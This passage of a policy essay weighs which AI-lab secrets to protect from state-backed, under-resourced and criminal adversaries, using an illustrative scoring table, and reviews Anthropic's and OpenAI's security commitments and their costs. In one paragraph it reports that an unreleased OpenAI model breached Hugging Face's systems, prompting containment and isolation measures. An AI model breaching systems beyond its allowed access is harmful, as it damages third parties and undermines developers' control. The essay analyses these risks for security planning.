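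If a laboratory's secrets are already exposed, it urgently needs better security for whatever it discovers next, but it gains nothing by protecting techniques that rivals already know. Aschenbrenner himself says that the infrastructure to protect weights will probably take many years to develop, so a developer that accepts his argument can't postpone work on weights. It can tighten access to new research within weeks while it redesigns its data centres.

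### A ranking for three adversaries

Much of the disagreement disappears once the adversary is specified. One rough way to compare artifacts is to calculate

priority = chance of theft × months saved × months the secret would otherwise last

The last factor gives extra weight to secrets that can help with several models. The table applies the formula to a state-backed laboratory with ample computing power, a skilled laboratory with a third as much, and a criminal group with neither skilled researchers nor its own chips. All the numbers are illustrative assumptions.

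| Artifact | Months the secret lasts | State-backed laboratory | Laboratory short of computing | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | 7 | 10% × 7 × 7 = **4.9** | 3% × 7 × 7 = **1.5** | 2% × 7 × 7 = **1.0** |
| Code and full recipe | 12 | 30% × 4 × 12 = **14.4** | 10% × 5 × 12 = **6.0** | 5% × 0 × 12 = **0** |
| Five short insights | 6 | 60% × 1.3 × 6 = **4.7** | 40% × 4 × 6 = **9.6** | 20% × 0 × 6 = **0** |
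| Reinforcement-learning environments | 6 | 15% × 1 × 6 = **0.9** | 10% × 1 × 6 = **0.6** | 5% × 0 × 6 = **0** |
| Outputs collected through the API | 3 | 90% × 1 × 3 = **2.7** | 90% × 2 × 3 = **5.4** | 50% × 0 × 3 = **0** |

The chances cover a one-year period. The weights stay useful for seven months, as in the earlier example of a 2026 model stolen as soon as its training finished. Together, the five insights give a compute multiplier of 1.8, which shortens a three-month training run by 1.3 months and a nine-month run by four. The laboratory with fewer chips gains more from them because its training run is longer.

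On these numbers, a developer worried about the state-backed laboratory should protect its code and recipe first. Weights would come first only if the chance of losing them rose above about 29%, or if the stolen model sped up the thief's research. If the model tripled the pace of that research for seven months, the thief would gain another 14 months of progress, and the score for weights would rise to 14.7, just above the score for code.

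Insights are the first thing to protect from the laboratory that is short of computing power, because it could get them by hiring people and they would let it do more with its few chips. The weights would save it more months, but it is unlikely to get them. The criminal group can use only the weights, and only if it rents enough servers to run them, though it might sell other files to a laboratory.

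The ranking depends on the formula as well as the numbers. For weights, the formula counts the same seven months twice, as time saved and as how long the secret lasts. If the secret's lifespan is left out, code still comes first for the state-backed laboratory, but outputs narrowly overtake insights for the laboratory with fewer chips. The scores also measure how much a theft helps an adversary build or obtain models, not how much harm it could do. A developer that mainly fears an attack with a stolen model could reasonably protect weights first, despite their score of 1.0 for the criminal group.

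### What laboratory policies protect

Published safety policies mostly put weights first. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 of which took effect in July 2026, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and recommends protections for each. For models that could help inexperienced people make chemical or biological weapons, the recommendations include precautions against opportunistic theft of weights. For models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, it recommends protection at roughly RAND's level 4. Anthropic presents these as recommendations for the whole industry and does not promise to meet them alone. None of the thresholds has a comparable standard for protecting insights.

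Nevo's argument about misuse probably explains the emphasis on weights. These policies address catastrophic harm, which someone who steals weights can cause without building anything. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) likewise says that its security standard aims to protect weights. Anthropic's legislative proposals (2026) count the theft of a powerful model's weights as a critical safety incident.

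Anthropic's security plans cover more than weights. Its 2024 plan included restricting access to training techniques and hyperparameters, and monitoring access to "high value IP" (intellectual property). In the roadmap it updated in October 2026, Anthropic aims by July 2027 to harden its systems against attempts to compromise "our model weights, model training, etc." It also aims to keep central records of all critical development work by January 2027, and to have AI search them for signs of theft or sabotage. These records could help catch an employee copying documents, but they would also be a valuable target.

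Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. The April 2025 version requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical". One of OpenAI's unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, might have reached the critical level for cyber capabilities. According to SecurityBrief Asia, OpenAI's new measures included stronger protection and encryption for weights, isolated test environments and restricted network access. Isolation can also make it harder to steal code and logs, though OpenAI introduced it in response to the risks from its own models.

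A policy that doesn't mention insights is weak evidence that the company leaves them unguarded. Any company has commercial reasons to protect its methods, and publishing details of its safeguards would help thieves. But outsiders can hold a developer to its public commitments, which cover insights much less than weights.

### What protection costs

Aschenbrenner argues that even if security measures slow research by 10%, a country is better off keeping its lead at 90% of the pace than having rivals steal everything. This assumes that theft would otherwise eliminate the whole lead. A developer slowed by 10% loses 1.2 months of progress a year. In the table above, code theft has a 30% chance of saving the state-backed laboratory four months, which is also 1.2 months on average. On those assumptions, the measures would have to stop every such theft just to offset the slowdown, unless they also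 protected other things or kept out several rivals.

Aschenbrenner's point about competition is stronger. A laboratory that alone accepts a slowdown to protect its secrets falls behind other American laboratories, while the whole country benefits from keeping those secrets from foreign rivals. If every laboratory accepts the same restrictions, none loses ground to the others. He also expects a sudden crackdown later to slow research more than gradual tightening now.

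Nobody has published a measurement of how much isolation slows AI research. Anthropic has built prototypes of isolated research environments and run workloads in them to find out how much they would reduce productivity. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it planned to start running some finished models in isolated environments soon, which is easier than isolating research. OpenAI's experience suggests that tighter controls of other kinds can also delay work. It paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, though it did so to contain its models, not to keep thieves out.

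Protection also has drawbacks for customers. Developers hide reasoning traces and token probabilities to hinder copying, but customers could use the traces to check an answer, and researchers use the probabilities to study how certain a model is. Hiding them may also do little to stop a rival that can do its own reinforcement learning, as the experiments on distillation showed. Identity checks and limits on bulk use don't remove information from the answers, but they burden small companies and independent researchers as well as rivals.

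Monitoring for suspicious patterns can conflict with customers' privacy. In *Previous goals*, an archive of its past safety commitments, Anthropic says that it promises many customers not to retain their data, but that extending this promise to everyone would greatly hamper its efforts to detect misuse. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that the company introduced a system in September 2026 that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring. Such a system might spot a suspicious request as it arrives, but distillation campaigns spread over thousands of accounts and several weeks, and a provider needs some lasting record to connect the requests.

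Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a developer is being careful. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models but may remove details of its training methods. It acknowledges each removal and aims to give a brief reason. When a report covers a model that can automate AI research, and the removals would prevent readers from judging the report's conclusions, Anthropic requires an outside review. At least one reviewer sees each part of the report with almost nothing removed and publishes a commentary without revealing confidential details such as the model's architecture or size. At least 200 employees also receive the full version, including some who can recognise a misleading summary.

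Each outside reviewer is another person who could leak. If 1,000 employees already know a secret and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, adding ten reviewers with the same risk barely changes the chance of a leak. If only 30 people know it, the ten reviewers raise that chance from 14% to 18%. Reviewers rarely need the exact code or hyperparameters to judge whether a model is dangerous, so a developer can reduce this risk by giving them the test results and access to the model, but not the full recipe. OpenAI also recommends security controls to the outside organisations that test its more dangerous models.
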